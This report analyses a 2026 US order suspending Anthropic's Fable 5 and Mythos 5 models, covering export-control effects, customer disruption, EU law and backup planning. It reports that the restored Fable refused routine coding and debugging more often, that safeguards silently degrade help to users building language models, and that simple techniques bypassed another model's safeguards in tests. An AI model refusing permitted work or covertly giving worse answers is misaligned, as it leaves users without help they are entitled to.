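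The agency also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, and that organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks with good security practice. A limit on Mythos 5 was unlikely to stop such attacks. The findings show that limits on the best models fail to prevent a great deal of harm, but they don't show that those limits achieve nothing.

Defenders can lose more than attackers from a limit because they are more likely to obey it. A hospital will not buy a stolen account, and its lawyers may not let it run a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3. An attacker who switches to that model meets little resistance. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the June controls handicapped defenders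 without deterring attackers. Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' open letter, told Hendrix that Fable 5 had looked very promising for automating attack detection (*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, 2026).

Access is only part of the defenders' problem, however. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers because autonomous defence was not mature enough to rely on. Attackers can tolerate repeated failures by an agent, but a bank cannot risk one shutting down its payment system by mistake. Taking a model away from defenders therefore probably harms the search for flaws, which AI already does well, more than it harms automated defence.

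### What followed the June 12 order abroad

Foreign suppliers quickly used the order to market their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as a model any company could download and use across borders. Stamos dated the release to 16 June. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Rio de Janeiro's city government also published an open model, built on Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba.

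Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to American policy. That is plausible for the marketing but not for the models, because a frontier-class model takes much longer than a day to train and release. They also cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, but both projects chose to build on Qwen in 2025, before the order, so it cannot have caused their choice. These examples show that governments wanted models they could control and that the order strengthened their argument for having them, but not that any government cancelled an American contract because of it.

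OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The first figure is consistent with a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That study put the weekly share as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and near 30% of all traffic in some weeks of 2025.

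The 61% figure is plausible but unconfirmed. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not give the dates or the number of models it covers, and a share among the top models is not comparable with a share of all traffic. OpenRouter's data also exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or an American developer's API directly. OpenRouter counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so a few customers running long jobs on cheap models can raise the share considerably.

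Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of the June order's effect, because it does not compare use before and after 12 June. Use of Chinese models was already growing quickly, and price was an obvious reason. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. No public data separates customers who left American models because of the order from those who left to save money.

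The order could still affect ordinary customers more than attackers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, but Stamos said it was only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. A business that wants reliable help with billing software may lose little by switching to GLM-5.2, while a hacker who needs Mythos-level exploits would lose a lot.

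### The encryption controls of the 1990s

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls for much of the 1990s, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have sent buyers to foreign suppliers before, and he lists encryption among the examples. He does not argue for exporting everything, because American technology would then also reach China and Russia.

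Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, software companies could easily export products only if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, while Americans could get 128-bit versions. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using computers at his institute and elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

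Anyone determined to get strong encryption had been able to since 1991, when the free program PGP began spreading online. The export controls probably delayed its use by people who kept their software's default settings, which would have helped intelligence agencies for some years. The controls also left a lasting weakness. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, so attackers could force a secure connection to use one.

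The comparison with AI fails partly because strong encryption was much easier to copy. A skilled programmer could write it from published mathematics, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and only a well-funded company could train it. Few suppliers can replace a frontier model, and they take months to do so. Encryption was also good enough once a foreign product had a 128-bit key that nobody could guess. After that, American companies had little left to withhold, but each new frontier model is again more capable than the available substitutes. Officials also have a stronger reason to restrict a model like Mythos, which people can use to attack as well as defend, than encryption, which mainly protects its users.

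The comparison with PGP fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because downloaded models, like copies of PGP, are hard to recall. If officials banned exports of American open-weight models, foreign users could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the ban would probably hurt American developers most.

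## What state limits mean for organisations that build on the models

Most businesses learned of the June 12 order from a software supplier. At 9:26 pm Eastern Time, about four hours after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the time. Both services track outages at cloud companies, but IsDown rated the incident "minor" and Pingoru rated it "major". Either rating could be right, depending on the customer, because the other models on AWS kept working. A company that had moved everything to Fable 5 had to find a replacement that night, while one that used Claude Opus 4.8 might not have noticed.

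### What customers met in June and July

The coding assistant GitHub Copilot dropped Fable 5 the same day and apologised for the disruption, according to GitHub (2026). The coding tool Cursor still offered Fable 5 in its menu but sent requests to another model, Composer 2.5. The user Paul_Harker reported this as a bug in *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*. Cursor's staff replied that Fable was unavailable and acknowledged that no message told users about the switch. Automatic substitution keeps a product running, but a firm that has tested its work on one model may not want to be switched to another without notice.

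The damage was probably small for most businesses. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that the models were only days old, so few companies had built them into products. There is no public estimate of the total loss. The best-documented commercial case is Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it lost its newest development tool "instantaneously". AISI, a public body, lost access while testing the models for the British government.

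Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere during the suspension, so *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) exaggerates when it describes European and Asian businesses as "locked out of their AI infrastructure" for 19 days. *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude generally available to business customers through its Foundry platform on 29 June, while the suspension was still in force.

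Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own products, on 1 July, and was partly available through Amazon Bedrock within hours. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's models, describes a test at 2:50 am Eastern Time that day. Fable answered through Bedrock's US route, but the global route returned errors and a third indicated that the model did not exist. A customer whose software used either of those two routes could easily have concluded that the model was still suspended. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return.

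The restored model also blocked routine coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's own apps sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Vercel, which passes requests from other companies' software to many models, restored Fable on 1 July and told customers to arrange their own substitutes. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) shows customers how to list other models to be tried in order when Fable refuses.

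Billing also limited access. Subscribers on several paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and then needed usage credits. McCann notes that standard Enterprise seats came with no Fable allowance, so an account without credits could not run the model even after the legal restriction ended.

Most of OpenAI's customers had not had access to GPT-5.6 before the government restricted it. Quartz reports that Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and that Amazon's Bedrock was one way for the 20 or so partners to get the model. Everyone else kept using GPT-5.5 and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6.

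### How a state order differs from a supplier's decision

Companies often retire models, usually with some warning. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that six models would leave Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each, though individual subscribers who had paid for a year could still use Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google Cloud gave 43 days' notice before shutting down xAI's Grok 4.1, and three months' notice for 16 open models it hosted.

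Suppliers can also cut off access to models abruptly. In May, GitHub removed every Gemini model from Copilot's web chat. GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026) announced the change afterwards and explained that a shorter list would make responses more reliable. On 17 June, a faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable everywhere for over an hour, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026).

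| Event in 2026 | Cause | Notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models leave GitHub Copilot | Planned retirement | 32 days | Permanent, with one exception |
| Grok 4.1 leaves Google Cloud | Planned retirement | 43 days | Permanent |
| Gemini models leave Copilot's web chat | GitHub's choice | None | No return date announced |
| Most frontier models vanish from Copilot | Technical fault | None | 69 minutes |
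| Fable 5 goes offline | US government order | None | 19 days |

The June order gave customers no notice, which was not unusual. The bigger difference was that nobody customers could call was able to help. A supplier that retires a model can explain why, extend the deadline for an important client or help customers move to another model. In June, Anthropic could not tell its customers when Fable would return, because officials would decide that.

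Forrester adds that the law may forbid a supplier from warning its customers. The concern is reasonable because an is-informed letter is private, but the law did not stop Anthropic from speaking in June. The company published a statement the same night, and nothing suggests that Lutnick told it to keep quiet.

A developer can also impose a limit that its customers never see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes an example from Fable 5's launch documentation. If a user asked for help building a frontier language model, Anthropic's safeguards would make Fable less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. The safeguards could alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings to do this.

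Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trained a small ranking model for a travel app, objected that ordinary software companies now do similar work and could not tell a hidden restriction from a bad answer. For the few firms affected, that could be worse than a public withdrawal, because they would not know they needed another model.

### Foreign staff and identity checks

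When a developer retires a model for commercial reasons, the change normally applies to every customer, but the June order depended on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreign nationals, a company with engineers in Seattle and Toronto would have had to divide its team. The law firm HSF Kramer warns that multinational teams may have a tool in the United States that they cannot lawfully share with foreign colleagues there or abroad.

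Blocking foreign employees' accounts might not be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a foreign employee may reach a restricted model through an internal chatbot, sales platform or code-review tool that calls it in the background. Some products automatically adopt a developer's latest model, so their owners could become subject to an export restriction on a model they did not deliberately choose.

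Companies also need to know whom such an order covers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) includes lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) among the foreign nationals affected, but the export regulations do not treat them as foreign persons. Mistakes can be costly. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department claim that its export checks discriminated against permanent residents by demanding unnecessary documents.

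During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Rumours then spread that Fable would return with compulsory identity checks and blocks based on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions could not substantiate the rumours, and Anthropic announced the model's return to users globally.

Forrester thinks developers may eventually have to verify their customers as banks do. It notes that Anthropic would have to rely on its resellers and business customers to check their own users. A small firm with a chatbot on its website could end up asking visitors for proof of citizenship.

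Identity checks would let a developer keep serving Americans under a future order against foreign customers. Foreign customers might be worse off, because officials would face less pressure at home to lift an order that didn't take the product away from American voters and businesses.

### The 30-day data rule

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic does not offer this for Fable 5, because it keeps both for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

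GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, and an administrator had to accept the data retention rule before anyone could use the model. GitHub's other Claude models kept zero data retention. Goargula AI News (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, but still sold the model to others. The publication also reports that Anthropic may keep flagged data for longer than 30 days.

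This is the developer's rule, but government involvement could make it matter more. One of Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls was that Anthropic report malicious activity to the government. A security firm whose authorised break-in tests look like attacks might reasonably ask what such a report would contain and whether anyone would tell the firm. The published terms do not cover either question.

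A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients zero data retention may have to stay with older models. Doing so would have protected it from the June suspension, since the order covered only the two models with the new retention rule.

### Approved customers and everyone else

The government's partial clearance of Mythos 5 on 26 June covered roughly 100 US organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that it also covered their foreign employees, so these organisations did not have to divide their teams. Other companies, foreign or American, had to wait, however carefully they vetted their staff.

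The disadvantage was modest for ordinary work because older models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still on sale. The delay mattered more in security, where a software company with early access could repair flaws in its products while competitors were still unaware of their own. An approved supplier might also win a contract by offering a model that its rivals could not.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected defenders on 30 September and made it generally available to cloud customers on 13 October, again after 13 days. A less restricted version for cyber defence remained limited to members of Google's Fairwind Program. Companies can apply to a programme like this, but nobody has published a way to apply for the government's approval. So a business that wants early access can do little except ask its supplier to nominate it.

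### What EU law gives downstream organisations

The EU's AI Act entitles companies that build on a model to information about it, but not to continued access. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation for these companies and keep it up to date. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own duties under the act. At a minimum, it covers:

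- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable uses;
- its release date, version and licence;
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of its training data.

Providers can protect trade secrets. They do not have to provide this documentation for a model released under a free and open-source licence unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also agreed to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

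A company can use this information to choose and test a backup. But Article 53 does not require a provider to warn customers about a suspension, offer a substitute or keep an old version running.

A company that retrains a model may become a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Teaching a model the style of a firm's contracts takes a tiny fraction of that. If the original figure is unknown, the company compares its own training with a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

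If a company's changes to a model exceed the threshold, its ordinary documentation duties cover only those changes. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the company must also meet the stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

Under a separate rule, a company that sells a high-risk product under its own name, such as software that screens job applicants, is responsible for it as a provider, even if it never retrained the underlying model. These duties now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Replacing the model in such a product could require a new assessment if the change affects compliance and the company had not planned for it. Companies should therefore include any backup model in their first assessment.

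EU financial firms have a more direct duty to prepare, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to have a tested exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. British regulators impose comparable requirements, and Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) predicts that these regulators will ask firms about their reliance on a single foreign AI provider.

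### Which precautions would have worked in June

A company first has to find out where it uses each model. Forrester recommends listing every process tied to a single named model and asking software suppliers which models their products contain. Since 30 October, Google Cloud customers have been able to log which model handled each Gemini or Claude request without recording the request itself. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to record when they lost access to a restricted model and what replaced it, and to check whether any supplier could still be sending requests to the restricted model.

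The usual precaution is to have a second supplier. The lawyer Burnside argues that a company need not use every provider at once, as long as one forced withdrawal cannot shut down its whole AI programme. But a replacement that looks equivalent may handle the same requests differently. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, it ignored the settings that many developers use to control how varied a model's answers are, and it rejected requests containing some other settings that earlier Flash models had accepted. A company that discovered this during an emergency would have to rewrite its software before it could restore service.

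Replacing a model can also break promises to customers. Greenberg Traurig advises checking contracts, data rules and industry requirements before moving work to another model. For example, a bank that has validated one model for summarising loan files may have to validate its replacement, though it can do much of this in advance.

The best backup model depends on the kind of disruption a company is preparing for. Vercel's sample list of substitutes for Fable has two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 would have worked throughout the June suspension, because the order named only Fable and Mythos, but neither substitute would help if an order covered the whole company. Another developer's newest model might also be unavailable. Between 26 June and 1 July, most customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. An older model from a different company would have been safer.

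Forrester advises against simply moving to a European or Chinese provider, though it supports using one as a backup. Each brings its own government's rules, and a Chinese provider may worry American businesses more. An executive named Warner expressed a similar view in Fortune (2026), saying that the pressing question for most businesses was not "whether to abandon U.S. technology overnight".

An open-weight model on a company's own machines is the only backup that no supplier can switch off. A model hosted by a cloud company gives much less protection. Google, for example, retired its 16 hosted open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Llama. Customers could still download the weights, but would need somewhere to run them.

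Running a model itself can be expensive for a company. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes in a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Smaller models cost far less to run and may be good enough for sorting emails or answering common questions. The company would also have to maintain the system and supply its own safeguards.

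Dividing work between models by difficulty is probably the cheapest precaution. If only a quarter of a company's tasks need the best model, it can run the rest on an older or open one all year. A suspension of the best model then interrupts much less of its business, and the company may also spend less on models day to day. But staff have to test which tasks belong in which group and repeat those tests as the models change.

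Contracts can reduce the financial damage but cannot keep a model running. Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements with AI providers let them suspend service to comply with regulation, and no court would make Anthropic defy a federal order for the sake of a service guarantee. A customer can still ask for:

- notice of any suspension as soon as the law allows;
- a refund of prepaid fees, and relief from minimum spending, while the model is off;
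- access to a named older model at an agreed price;
- a right to leave if the suspension lasts beyond a set number of days;
- a visible warning whenever the supplier substitutes another model.

Large customers are much more likely than small ones to get these terms. Even a full refund would cover only the price of the service, not the sales a company lost without it.

### What preparation is worth

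A hypothetical company depends on a single frontier model. Each year, there is a 20% chance that a government will suspend the model for 18 days. The company loses $50,000 a day while its product is down and $10,000 a day once it has switched to a weaker substitute. Switching takes 10 days if the company has not prepared and one day if it has.

| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no service | 10 | 1 |
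| Cost of those days | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Days on the substitute | 8 | 17 |
| Cost of those days | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Loss per suspension | $580,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected loss per year, at 20% | $116,000 | $44,000 |

Preparation saves an expected $72,000 a year, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much a year on it. A company that could not survive a single $580,000 loss might sensibly spend more.

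Preparation saves $360,000 in each suspension, so its expected yearly value is $360,000 multiplied by the chance of a suspension that year.

| Yearly chance of a suspension | Expected loss, unprepared | Expected loss, prepared | Value of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,800 | $2,200 | $3,600 |
| 5% | $29,000 | $11,000 | $18,000 |
| 20% | $116,000 | $44,000 | $72,000 |
| 50% | $290,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 |

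Nobody can estimate this chance well from a single order, so it is easier to start with the cost of a backup. If a tested backup costs $30,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance is above about 8% ($30,000 divided by $360,000). The company then only has to decide whether the risk is above that level. It can include any other event that would take the model away for a similar time, such as a dispute with the supplier, because the same backup would help.

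In this example, preparation is worth less if the suspension is short. In a three-day suspension, the unprepared company loses $150,000 and the prepared one $70,000, so at the same 20% chance, preparation would be worth only $16,000 a year. A suspension longer than 10 days does not make preparation more valuable, because by then even the unprepared company has switched.

Dividing the work could save more than the backup does. If only a quarter of the unprepared company's business depended on the frontier model, and its losses fell in proportion, its expected loss would drop by $87,000 a year, from $116,000 to $29,000, without a second supplier. Adding the backup would save another $18,000.

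These figures assume that the backup is available when the company needs it. A suspension could also remove the backup, for example if the same order covered both developers. If that happened in one suspension out of four, and the company then took the full 10 days to find another model, the value of preparation would fall from $72,000 to $54,000 a year.
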